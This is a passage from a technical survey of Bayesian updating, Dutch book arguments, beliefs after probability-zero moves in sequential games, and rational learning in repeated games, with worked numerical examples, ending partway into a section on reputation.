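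*Dutch book arguments and consistency* argues that the Dutch book argument works only against someone who follows an updating rule laid down in advance. If a person simply changes his mind after seeing the evidence, a bettor who cannot predict the change cannot prepare for it. Skyrms accepts this. He thinks Lewis's proof shows that Bayes' rule is the only coherent rule in a certain setting, but leaves open whether a person must have a rule at all.

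The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that the victim will see the trap coming and refuse the first bets. Skyrms replies that the bettor can wait. If the player refuses today and the opponent then cooperates, the bettor will still offer 0.667 for a bet that pays 1 if the opponent is friendly, and the player will accept because that will be his fair price. But the player now thinks the bet will be worth 0.8 in that event. Since he gives that event probability one half, he expects to lose 0.067 by refusing today, the same as his sure loss if he accepts. If the bettor adds a tiny bonus to each transaction, the player prefers the sure loss because it involves four transactions instead of one. The threat to wait is also credible, since a Bayesian bettor expects to profit from the later deal.

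Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos reject the whole approach in *Against Conditionalization* (1990). They argue that anyone who can do arithmetic will turn down a package of bets that is certain to lose, whatever his degrees of belief, so such a package is no evidence that the beliefs are irrational. Skyrms's patient bettor meets part of this objection, because the later deal on its own is not a certain loss and arithmetic gives the player no reason to refuse it. But the loss is then only an expected one, calculated from probabilities that the player no longer holds. The argument can therefore persuade only a player who sees a reason to honour his earlier probabilities, and such a player already accepts dynamic consistency.

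Posted odds may also differ from beliefs. Weinstein cites work by Border and Segal showing that a bookmaker facing customers with their own opinions may gain by setting odds that violate Bayes' rule.

Perhaps the most awkward objection is that a Dutch book argument of the same form as the one for Bayes' rule supports a principle few people accept. The Reflection Principle requires that a person's current probability for a claim, on the supposition that he will later give it probability p, be p. Skyrms discusses Ulysses, who expects that on hearing the Sirens he will be sure it is safe to sail towards them. Reflection would require him to believe now that, if he hears them, sailing towards them is safe. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the Dutch books that matter from those a sensible person can ignore. The argument for Bayes' rule passes her test, but the one for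 Reflection fails. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test because it sets too high a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Skyrms agrees that rationality does not require coherence regardless of the consequences.

### Consistent and wrong

The square-root player loses money because he plans with one set of probabilities and updates with another. He values the bet at 0.1 using cooperation rates of 80 and 20 per cent, then forms a belief that those rates do not support. Suppose he had thought all along that a friendly opponent cooperates two times in three and a hostile one time in three. Bayes' rule would then give him the same belief, 0.667, after a cooperative move. But he would value the bet at 1/3 × 1 − 1/6 × 3 = −1/6 from the start and refuse it, so the trader could not exploit him.

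Noor and Yang state the general result that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent if and only if he acts as a Bayesian with some view of how the signals arise, and that his choices among bets on both types and moves reveal exactly one such view. This view may be false, because consistency only requires his later beliefs to fit his earlier ones. A player who wrongly thinks that friendly opponents cooperate two times in three passes up a bet that is actually worth 0.1, and he may do so repeatedly, but nobody can lead him into a certain loss.

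Someone who updates less than the odds he was told would imply is therefore not necessarily inconsistent. To show inconsistency, an observer must also know how that person would have bet on the signals beforehand.

A player's beliefs alone are weak evidence of whether he follows Bayes' rule. A common test is whether his average belief after the news equals his belief before it. The Bayesian in the example moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal odds, and the square-root player to 0.667 or 0.333, so both average 0.5 and pass. The beliefs are even weaker evidence if we don't know how likely the player thought each move was. Noor and Yang cite a result by Shmaya and Yariv (2016) that, with two types and two moves, the beliefs are then compatible with Bayes' rule whenever the prior lies strictly between the two posteriors. For example, a player who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 after cooperation and to 0.45 after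 defection could be a Bayesian who expected cooperation only one time in nine.

Rules like the square root also occur in statistics, where people replace likelihoods with other scores. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) offers a quick check, which is to add up the altered likelihoods of all possible moves for each type. If every type gives the same total, dividing by that total yields proper likelihoods, and the player is a Bayesian who uses those. The square-root player meets this condition, since 0.894 and 0.447 add up to 1.342 for both types, and dividing gives 2/3 and 1/3. Unequal totals do not always rule out a Bayesian reading, although the paper states that they do. If the hostile type cooperates half the time, for example, the totals are about 1.34 and 1.41, but a Bayesian who thinks the hostile type cooperates 58.1 per cent of the time and the other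 type 73.5 per cent would reach the same beliefs as the square-root player after either move.

One can explain away nearly anything if one is free to choose the player's view of the signal. Noor and Yang therefore ask for a reason why this view differs from what the player was told, and they explore distrust. Their player gives weight τ to the stated account of the signal and 1 − τ to some alternative, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. Suppose the alternative is that the moves are coin tosses unrelated to type. With τ = 5/9, the chance that a friendly opponent cooperates becomes 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3, and the chance that a hostile one does becomes 1/3. The square-root player in the example therefore behaves just like someone who gives weight 5/9 to what he was told.

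The square-root player and the distrustful player respond differently when cooperation is rarer. If friendly opponents cooperate 8 per cent of the time and hostile ones 2 per cent, the ratio is still 4 to 1, so the Bayesian with full trust reaches 0.8 and the square-root player 0.667, as before. The distrustful player reaches only 0.533, because a cooperative move is now far more likely under his coin-toss story than under the official one. Noor and Yang's example is a text message that asks for money and seems to come from a sibling. The message is probably genuine if the sibling texts all the time, but a scam is easier to suspect if he almost never does. The distrustful player must keep his degree of trust and his alternative story fixed across everything the same source might tell him. If he adjusts them to suit each message, a bookmaker may again be able to profit from his changes of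 mind.

All of this assumes that the player can assign probabilities to what he might hear. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, study people who cannot. In their example, a patient's treatment may bring no, partial or complete improvement, and the patient learns that 80 per cent of similar patients improved. This report does not exclude any of the three results, so it is not an event in the sense used above, and Bayes' rule does not apply without a model of how such reports come about. If every possible report is added to the list of states, almost any way of updating counts as Bayesian for some prior. Dominiak and colleagues instead extend dynamic consistency to such reports. This leads to a natural rule, under which the patient sets the probability of improvement to 80 per cent and keeps the old odds between partial and complete improvement.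 Prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for no, partial and complete improvement become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, with the last two still at 3 to 2.

### Planning around one's own bias

The trader's scheme depends on the player not foreseeing how he will update. *Non-Bayesian updating* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2008) models a player who does foresee it. He has a view of the future that he considers correct, and he knows that news will tempt him to depart from it. He might get carried away by a good signal, or feel after a run of bad ones that a good one is due. Resisting the temptation lowers his utility, so he compromises and acts on a belief that puts weight α on the view he considers correct and 1 − α on the tempting one.

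The square-root player fits this description if the correct belief after cooperation is 0.8, the temptation is to stay at 0.5, and α is 5/9. Suppose he holds the bet from before and can cancel it for free. Keeping it is worth 0.2 under the correct belief and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 under the tempting one, while cancelling is worth 0 under both. In the model, the cost of resisting temptation is (1 − α)/α times the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the most tempting one, so the cost of keeping the bet is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Keeping it is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and he will cancel.

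He can work all this out before the opponent moves. The bet with a right to cancel is worth nothing to him, since he knows he will cancel. Without that right, the bet is worth 0.2 with probability one half, so its expected value is 0.1. He would therefore pay up to 0.1 to give up the right to cancel, whereas a Bayesian would never pay to lose an option. He would also refuse to buy the trader's bet for 0.05, because he foresees paying another 0.30 to get out of it. His behaviour is coherent even though he does not update by Bayes' rule.

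But foresight helps the player only if he can commit himself in advance. Skyrms's patient bettor makes no offer until the opponent has cooperated, and by then the player will sell for 0.667 what he previously valued at 0.8. Epstein and colleagues do not dispute that their player is dynamically inconsistent, in that he would undo a commitment if he could. They show that he can know this and choose as well as possible given it.

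Their framework also covers learning over many rounds. One rule mixes the Bayesian update with the old belief, as cursed sequential equilibrium does, and a weight of 4/9 on the old belief takes the player from 0.5 to 0.667. Another rule gives too much weight to the data by mixing the Bayesian update with the belief of someone who began with no opinion. In a companion paper, Epstein and colleagues show that people who underreact still discover the true process with probability one if they see enough repetitions, while people who overreact may become certain of something false. By this standard, underreacting does less harm in the long run than overreacting, though both are inconsistent.

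### Keeping the plan and dropping consequentialism

Mark Machina, an economist who defends alternatives to expected utility, objects to the other premise. In a 1989 article he describes a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. She tosses, and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another one. If only the remaining options matter, his argument is sound, and she will never stop tossing. Machina thinks she should tell him that he has had his chance, because the risk he ran still bears on what she should do, even though it is over.

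A mother who reasons this way carries out her plan, so she is dynamically consistent, and a trader cannot profit by counting on her to change her mind. But she gives up consequentialism. Two people with the same beliefs and options may then be right to choose differently because of outcomes that never happened, and each has to remember those outcomes to choose well.

*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2018) describes choice over time as one of the main challenges for non-expected-utility theories, and critics have used the difficulty against the whole literature on ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. An expected-utility player gains nothing from Machina's approach. If he is consistent, his odds among the states still possible are the Bayesian ones, whatever he would have received in the states now ruled out.

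### Patterns that the prior left out

Weinstein objects that Bayes' rule is rigid. If a person is sure that a coin is fair and it lands heads 100 times in a row, he must still give heads a probability of one half on the next toss. He can avoid this by starting with some doubt about the coin's bias, so that a long run of heads will convince him that it has two heads. But if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, he will become ever more certain that these are independent tosses of a fair coin, even though the pattern is obvious.

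The player facing a friendly or hostile opponent has the same trouble, because his prior allows only for opponents who cooperate at random with a fixed probability each round. If the opponent instead alternates, starting with cooperation, the player's belief that the opponent is friendly rises to 0.8 after each cooperative move and returns to 0.5 after each defection. When his belief is 0.8, he expects cooperation in the next round with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but the opponent always defects in that round.

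One answer is that his prior should have given some weight to alternation, and to every other pattern that might ever convince him. Weinstein thinks this is too demanding, like forcing a chess player to settle his entire strategy before the first move. In practice people hold a simple model, check it against the evidence, and replace it if it fails badly. Replacing it breaks Bayes' rule and so exposes them to a Dutch book, but Weinstein proves that the certain loss is small if replacements are rare. It is at most the probability, by the person's initial beliefs, that he will ever abandon Bayes' rule, times the most he stakes along any course of events. If someone replaces his model only when it fails a test at the 1 per cent level, and never stakes more than 100 in all, his certain loss is at most 1.

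The bound depends on the total probability that a person replaces his model. Every particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely unlikely, so a person who treats each one as a reason for a new model will always replace his, and the bound then gives no protection. The square-root player is in that position because he departs from Bayes' rule after every move. The bound also holds whatever new model the person adopts, so it doesn't help him choose one.

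## What to believe after a move that had probability zero

When an opponent makes a move that the player gave probability zero, Bayes' rule doesn't determine the player's new beliefs, because applying it would mean dividing by zero. Dynamic consistency doesn't determine them either, since the player's earlier ranking of plans did not depend on what would happen after such a move.

Events of probability zero can still affect how people play. Two grim trigger players who trust each other cooperate forever because each would punish a defection, though neither expects one. Whether that threat is credible depends on what the punisher would want to do after a defection he had thought impossible, which depends on what he would then believe.

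Subgame perfection is enough when everyone sees every move and knows all the payoffs, but not when a player must act without knowing exactly what has happened. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a game that can be described with two doors. Player 1 can stay out and get 1, or come in by the left or the right door. Player 2 hears him come in but cannot see which door he used, and has to guess. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1 gets 2 if the guess is "left" and 0 if it is "right", whichever door he used.

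In one equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would respond to entry by guessing "right". That guess is best only if player 2 would believe that player 1 had used the right door. If he would believe that player 1 had used the left door, he would guess "left", and player 1 should enter. The same problem arises in the bargaining model of *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), where the price the proposer quotes depends on how the receiver would interpret a price he never expected to hear.

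### One free update

Suppose a player is certain that his opponent will always cooperate, but the opponent defects in the first round. The player may now think it equally likely that the opponent always defects or that the opponent slipped once and will cooperate from now on for as long as the player does. He could also put the odds of a slip at 9 to 1, or at 1 to 19.

Once he has settled on a new belief, Bayes' rule applies to it. At even odds he expects cooperation in the second round with probability one half. If he sees it, the probability of a slip becomes

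(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The player must now be certain that the opponent slipped, even if he had given the slip only one chance in a hundred. The argument from dynamic consistency applies to this second update because cooperation had a positive probability when he made his new plans.

His choice of belief after the surprise determines what he does. He faces the same decision as the player with two possible opponents, except that the slip replaces grim trigger. With δ = 0.9, he should cooperate once more if he gives the slip a probability above 2/19. A player who gives it a probability of 1/2 forgives and one who gives it 1/20 punishes, even though they held the same belief before the defection.

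### Small mistakes

In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed the best-known way to choose beliefs after a move that had probability zero. Their sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for every point at which a player has to move. They suppose that every player makes small mistakes, independently at different points, so that every move has some positive probability and Bayes' rule applies everywhere. The beliefs they allow are the limits of the resulting Bayesian beliefs as the mistakes shrink towards zero. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every point onwards, given these beliefs.

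In the example, this method rules out the even odds. If the opponent plans to cooperate throughout a game with a fixed number of rounds, but defects by mistake with probability ε in each round, then one defection has probability of about ε and two have probability ε². After the first defection, the chance of a second is therefore only ε, which shrinks to zero, so the player must conclude that he saw an isolated slip.

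A theorist who wants the player to suspect a stubborn opponent has to include that type in the game. Suppose the opponent is ordinary or stubborn with equal odds, and both types plan to cooperate in the first round. After defecting, an ordinary opponent plans to return to cooperating and a stubborn one plans to keep defecting. If both types defect by mistake in the first round with probability ε, the player still gives them even odds after seeing a defection. If ordinary opponents make this mistake with probability ε² and stubborn ones with probability ε, the player becomes certain, as ε goes to zero, that he faces a stubborn one. The definition doesn't determine which mistakes are rarer, so any belief about the type is possible.

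If the player is certain that his opponent is stubborn, cooperation in the second round would be another surprise. Either an ordinary opponent made one rare mistake, with probability ε², or a stubborn one made two common mistakes, with probability ε × ε if stubborn opponents make mistakes at the same rate in both rounds. These probabilities are equal, so the player returns to even odds.

### Conditional probability systems

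A theorist can also leave out the mistakes and give the player a probability for every event conditional on every other, including conditions that have probability zero. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied such conditional probability systems in 1955, and the economist Roger Myerson used them for games in 1986. The main requirement is the chain rule. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then

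P(A given C) = P(A given B) × P(B given C).

In the example, let C be a defection in the first round, B a defection followed by cooperation, and A a single slip. At even odds, the player assigns both A and B a probability of one half given C. By the chain rule, ½ = P(A given B) × ½, so he must be certain of a slip once he sees cooperation. At the start of the game, the defection had probability zero, so the chain rule becomes 0 = P(A given C) × 0, which holds for any value of P(A given C).

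A complete system is unwieldy because a game with only six possible endings needs more than four thousand conditional probabilities. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) proves that two numbers for each point in the game are enough. The first is a rank, which measures how strongly the players disbelieve that play will get there, and the second is a probability that compares points of equal rank. One can think of the ranks as an ordered list of theories about how people play. When events refute the current theory, the players move on to the next. In the example, the first theory is that the opponent always cooperates, and the second is the even mixture of a slip and constant defection. Cooperation in the second round rules out constant defection but is consistent with a slip, so the players keep the second theory.

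In Merotto and Wolitzky's equilibrium, players act optimally, and their beliefs fit one conditional probability system that they all share. Unlike sequential equilibrium, it lets players think that past mistakes had a common cause. In their example, three firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investors minus 1.5, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and firm C sees B's choice but not A's before making its own. In equilibrium all three invest.

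Suppose C sees that B has not invested. C then earns 0.5 by investing if A invested and loses 0.5 if A did not. Under sequential equilibrium, B's mistake is no evidence about A, so C still invests. Merotto and Wolitzky allow C to suspect that a shock hit both firms, in which case C may stay out. But C can't expect the shock to affect later choices, because players in their model always believe that the others will follow their equilibrium strategies from then on.

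### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and plain consistency

Merotto and Wolitzky's concept is one of many called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. All of them require players to choose optimally at every point given their beliefs, and to use Bayes' rule for events that have positive probability under the equilibrium strategies. They differ in what they require after a move that had probability zero. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, notes that it is not obvious how to define consistency between different players' beliefs, and that game theorists have proposed several definitions.

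The weakest version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium places no restriction on beliefs after a move that had probability zero. Watson (2025) gives an example of the problems this can cause in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*. The state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Player 1 does not know the state, but he chooses a test whose result player 2 will see. Player 2 then takes action 0, which gives him a payoff of 0, or action 1, which gives him 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 prefers that player 2 take action 1 in either state.

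Player 1's best test always reports 1 in state 1 and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, player 2 gives state 1 a probability of 2/3, which makes him just willing to take action 1, so he takes it three times in four overall. But under the weakest definition there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses a test that reveals the state exactly, and gets action 1 only half the time. If player 1 switched to the better test and it reported 1, player 2 would become certain that the state was 0. Player 2 would be treating the choice of test as evidence about the state, which player 1 did not know when he chose.

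Watson's remedy is plain consistency, which applies when a player's beliefs about two parts of the others' behaviour are independent and he learns one thing about each part. If what he learned about the first part had positive probability, he must update his beliefs about that part by Bayes' rule, even if what he learned about the second had probability zero. For example, suppose he thought that player 2 would choose c, d or e with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. He then learns that player 1 has made a move he had ruled out, and that player 2 did not choose c. He must now give d a probability of 1/4 and e a probability of 3/4. Several rival definitions would let him believe anything about d and e.

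Under plain consistency, player 2 in the testing game cannot infer anything about the state from the choice of test, so player 1 chooses the better test in every equilibrium. In the investment game, plain consistency, like sequential equilibrium, requires C to still expect A to have invested. It also rules out the even odds in the two-round version of the first example, because a player who believed that the opponent's moves in different rounds were independent cannot treat one defection as evidence about the next.

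Unlike sequential equilibrium, Watson's plain consistency does not require two players who have seen the same events to reach the same belief. He presents it as a condition that theorists can apply as widely or as narrowly as a problem needs. Economists are often vague about what they require of beliefs. Among ten articles on games of this kind in five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023, Watson counted one that never formally defined its equilibrium concept and seven that did not analyse a fully specified game. He puts one of his own earlier articles in the second group.

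### Checking one move at a time

A repeated game has too many strategies to compare them all. The one-shot deviation principle makes this unnecessary, because a plan is optimal from every point onwards if the player can never gain by changing a single move and then returning to the plan.

Watson proves for finite games that if no single change to a player's plan raises his payoff, no combination of changes does. The proof assumes a condition Watson calls minimal consistency. The player must keep the same plan for later moves, and from each of his decisions to the next he must update his beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose that changing several moves would raise his payoff, and consider the last of these changes. When he reaches that point, his belief is the Bayesian update of the belief he started from, so he judges the change by the same odds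 as he did at the outset. Since no single change raises his payoff, he can undo this one without loss. He can then undo the one before it, and so on until he is back at the original plan, which therefore gives him at least as high a payoff as the changed one. With discounting, the principle also holds in games that never end, because changes far enough in the future barely affect his payoff.

The argument fails if the player's odds shift for no reason between one decision and the next, or stay the same when they should move. Return to the player who gives even odds to a slip and to constant defection, with δ = 0.9, and suppose that he plans to defect forever. His options are worth the following:

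| Plan from now on | If the opponent slipped | If he always defects | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 46 | 40 | 43 |
| **Cooperate once, then always defect** | 49.4 | 36 | 42.7 |
| **Cooperate first, then copy** | 80 | 36 | 58 |

Suppose he stays at even odds even after the opponent cooperates. A single round of cooperation then looks like a small loss in every round, so his plan passes the one-shot test at every point, although by his own odds he could have 58 instead of 43. If he used Bayes' rule, one cooperative move would make him certain of the slip. Cooperating once more would then be worth 49.4 against 46, and his plan would fail the test. The weakest version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits the unchanging belief because the whole branch began with a move of probability zero.

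### How much to rule out

All the definitions above except the weakest require the player to return to Bayes' rule after the surprise. Game theorists disagree about the first belief he forms, and some think that even sequential equilibrium restricts it too little. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes a sequential equilibrium in which a player who goes back to a safe option after an experiment convinces the other player that the experiment succeeded, even though a player whose experiment had succeeded would never gain by choosing the safe option.

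Milchtaich's broader objection is that equilibrium strategies have to be optimal, but a theorist can choose beliefs after a surprise almost at will. These beliefs can't be called a convention among the players either, because the situation never arises. An earlier version of his paper, Milchtaich (2023), gives an example with a dollar in one of two boxes. Player 1 knows which box it is in and offers to sell the information. Player 2 can pay, or can refuse and open one box himself, with an even chance of finding the dollar. Any price from 0 to 50 cents can be an equilibrium price. If it is 10 cents, for instance, player 2 would take a demand for 30 cents as proof that the dollar was in the blue box and would open that box without paying, so player 1 never asks for 30 cents.

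Milchtaich proposes agnostic sequential equilibrium, in which a player's response to a surprise must be best under every belief that explains the surprise without unnecessary deviations. He proves that strategies meet this condition exactly when they form a sequential equilibrium with all the beliefs that Kreps and Wilson allow, not just some of them. In the game with the doors, the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out doesn't meet the condition, because player 2's guess of "right" is bad if player 1 came in on the left. The equilibrium in which player 1 comes in on the left and player 2 guesses "left" does meet it.

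Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, but some have no agnostic one. If staying out were worth 3 to player 1, he would always stay out, and no guess would be best under both beliefs about an intruder. Milchtaich therefore leaves the guess unspecified. The solution then includes only player 1's decision to stay out, which is enough to predict the outcome. In the game with the boxes, the same approach gives player 1 a unique payoff of 50 cents.

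Others think that a belief should reflect why a player would make the surprising move. Suppose player 1 can stay out and get 0 or go in, and after he goes in both players choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. If both choose left, each gets 1, and every other outcome gives each of them −1 or less. In one equilibrium player 1 stays out because both would choose right. If he goes in anyway, sequential equilibrium requires player 2 to believe that he will still choose right, although that always gives him less than staying out. It seems more sensible to conclude that he went in to play left. This reasoning, called forward induction, treats one departure from the plan as a sign of another, so it conflicts with Milchtaich's preference for the simplest explanation.

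The type of game also affects the choice. Kreps and Wilson's definition does not cover games in which a player chooses from a continuum, such as any price between 0 and 1, though *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) extends it to some of these. Researchers also continue to propose intermediate definitions. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* (Bonanno, 2010) bases one on a logical theory of how to revise beliefs. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria and Cross-Pair Independence from Common Actions* (Dilmé, 2026) compares the likelihoods of two histories after cancelling the moves they share.

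Merotto and Wolitzky's case for allowing a common cause is persuasive when firms share a market, but much less so when two strangers make unrelated errors. No single restriction on beliefs seems right for both situations. Players can't learn from their own experience which restriction is right, because in equilibrium they never reach the branch where it would apply. For the same reason, a false belief about that branch can last.

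## The Bayesian view: learning the opponent's strategy from a prior

In the Bayesian view, a player starts the repeated game with one prior over his opponent's strategies for the whole game, chooses a best reply to it, and updates it after every round. Bayes' rule determines what he should believe next on the branches that play reaches.

The Bayesian view has several advantages. Because the player updates by Bayes' rule, his initial plan remains a best reply after every history he thought possible, so he has no reason to abandon it after any of them. He can also allow for opponents who retaliate, forgive or learn, since a strategy specifies a response to every history. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game if their beliefs meet one condition, even though no one tells them to play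 an equilibrium.

A prior over strategies reduces to one forecast after each history. In the earlier example, the opponent cooperates 80 per cent of the time if friendly and 20 per cent if hostile. The player expects cooperation with probability 0.5 in the first round, 0.68 after one cooperative move and about 0.76 after two. He acts as if he were certain to face a single opponent who cooperates with those probabilities. The theorem therefore compares the probabilities the player expects with those the real strategies produce.

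### The theorem

Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, gives a compact modern statement. The players repeat a stage game with finitely many moves forever, discount later payoffs and see every move. Their real strategies generate a probability distribution μ over infinite sequences of play. Player i's own strategy and his beliefs about the others generate another distribution, μᵢ, which is what he expects. Kalai and Lehrer assume that

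- each player's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs, and
- μ is absolutely continuous with respect to every μᵢ, which means that any event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under μᵢ.

Then, with probability 1, for every ε > 0 there is a round T such that at every later round the distribution of the remaining play is within ε of the distribution generated by some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. Two distributions are within ε of each other if the probabilities they assign to every event differ by at most ε.

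A simpler condition, called a grain of truth, implies absolute continuity. A player's belief contains a grain of truth if μᵢ = λμ + (1 − λ)ν for some positive λ and some distribution ν. A prior has this form if it gives any positive weight λ to the strategies the others really use, whatever else it includes.

The theorem requires each player to know his own payoffs, but he need not know the others' payoffs or assume that they are rational or that they learn as he does.

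The condition holds automatically in one familiar case. Suppose each player has one of finitely many types, his type determines his own payoffs, and everybody plays an equilibrium of the game with unknown types. Each player then knows what every type would do and gives the true type some weight, so his belief contains a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that the players eventually play almost as if they knew each other's payoffs, even if they never learn them. Levy's examples include successive auctions and firms that compete for years without knowing each other's costs. Outside such cases it is much harder to say whether an open-minded prior can contain a grain of truth, though *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies for which it can.

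### Counting surprises

The arithmetic behind the proof is easiest to follow when nobody randomises. Suppose the player's prior gives weight 0.01 to his opponent's true strategy, which predicts each of the opponent's moves with certainty. If the player gave the actual move probability π, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on the true strategy by 1/π.

A move that he gave less than even odds therefore more than doubles the weight. Six such moves raise it from 0.01 to more than 0.64, and a seventh would raise it above 1.28, which is impossible for a probability. So the opponent can make at most six such moves in the whole infinite game.

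A player can wrongly predict cooperation six times before he learns that his opponent always defects. Suppose he gives a 1 per cent chance that the opponent will defect forever, and otherwise expects the opponent to start cooperating for good within six rounds. In each of those rounds, if the opponent has not yet cooperated, the player gives a chance of about 54 per cent that he will start. If the opponent always defects, the player's weight on constant defection climbs from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.46, and reaches 1 after the sixth round.

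The size of the prior weight matters little. Reducing it from 0.01 to one in a million raises the limit on rounds in which the player gave the actual move less than 50 per cent from six to 19. Requiring better forecasts raises the limit more. With a weight of 0.01, there can be up to 43 rounds in which he gave the actual move less than 90 per cent, and up to 458 in which he gave it less than 99 per cent.

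The posterior probability a player assigns to his opponent's true strategy need not approach 1. A player who keeps cooperating cannot tell grim trigger from unconditional cooperation. If his prior puts 0.9 on grim trigger and 0.1 on unconditional cooperation, and the opponent's strategy is unconditional cooperation, the probability he assigns to it stays at 0.1 forever.

His forecasts still become accurate. At any point, his weight on the opponent's true strategy is its prior weight divided by the product of the probabilities he gave to the opponent's actual moves so far. This weight cannot exceed 1, so with a prior weight of 0.01 the product never falls below 0.01. The product of the probabilities from round t onwards must therefore approach 1 as t grows. This second product is the probability he gives, at round t, to the opponent's entire actual future play, so he eventually predicts the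 whole future, not just the next move.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result, which covers strategies that may randomise, in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it using two people who hold different views, P and Q, of a random process and watch it indefinitely. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with probability 1 under Q, their forecasts of the entire future become arbitrarily close. In the repeated game, Q is the truth and P is the player's belief, so the player must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, but may also give it to events that can't happen.

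The idea of the proof is to track the ratio between the true probability of the moves so far and their probability under the belief. Absolute continuity ensures that this ratio converges to a positive, finite number. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, the belief and the truth must assign almost the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

When the opponent randomises, an unlikely move doesn't prove the forecast wrong, so an average error has to replace the count of wrong forecasts. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) measures the error in a round by relative entropy, which is the average, under the true odds, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast probability. If the true strategy has prior weight 0.01, the player gives every history at least one hundredth of its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio for a whole history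 is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. That logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the separate rounds, so the expected errors over the whole game add up to at most about 4.6.

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 2/3 in each round, and the player believes the probability is 1/2. The error is then about 0.057 per round, so on average the player can be this far off in at most 81 rounds. Learning a randomised strategy takes much longer than learning a deterministic one.

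### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

Players who choose best replies and forecast accurately are close to what Kalai and Lehrer call a subjective equilibrium in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs, and those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to the resulting play, so further observation cannot change his mind about those probabilities.

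A subjective equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 0, 10 and 4 and δ = 0.9, suppose both players cooperate whatever happens, and each is sure that the other plays grim trigger. Cooperation is a best reply to grim trigger, and each sees the cooperation he expected. But either player would get 100 instead of 80 by always defecting, because the other would in fact keep cooperating.

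The play is nevertheless the same as in the Nash equilibrium where both players really do play grim trigger. The same argument works in general because every move is public. We can keep the players' behaviour on the path and change only what happens off it, so that if one player departs, the others respond as he believed they would. He already thought departing was not worthwhile given that response, so he has no reason to depart now that the response is real. Kalai and Lehrer show that the argument survives small errors, so if forecasts are nearly accurate, play is close to that of an approximate equilibrium.

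Kalai and Lehrer left open whether the players must also approach an exact equilibrium. Levy showed with a six-player game that they need not. On certain dates, four of the players choose between left and right. Each is indifferent when the probability he gives to a fifth player choosing left equals the cube of the amount by which the others' probability of choosing left exceeds one half. The fifth player in fact never chooses left on those dates. If the four wrongly give it a chance of one in a million, they each choose left 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, so the error in play is much larger than the error in belief. Levy makes the errors in belief shrink fast enough for the beliefs to contain a grain of truth, but slowly enough that an observer with the full infinite record could always tell the play from that of any exact equilibrium. His payoffs are very special, and he does not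 know whether the same can happen with two players or with typical payoffs.

Over any fixed number of rounds ahead, play does approach exact equilibria. This is arguably the standard that counts for players who discount the future, and play can meet it without absolute continuity. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 1995) gives an example in which two players each get 2 if they coordinate on one move, 1 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Each believes the other's moves are tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Fictitious play amounts to holding such a belief.

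Both players choose the better move in every round, which is a Nash equilibrium. After 99 rounds, each expects the other to make that move in the next round with probability 100/101, and in all of the next ten rounds with probability 0.91. But each assigns probability 0 to the other making it forever, which is what happens. Sandroni also proves that absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for accurate forecasts of the entire future. Whether absolute continuity is too strong a condition depends on how much the distant future matters.

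### Reputation

In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, every player learns, but none has to think about what the others are learning from him. A patient player can gain by doing so, and his gain can be worked out from the same count of surprises. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies one long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play.

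Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the result with a firm that chooses high or low effort and customers who choose a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first.

| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
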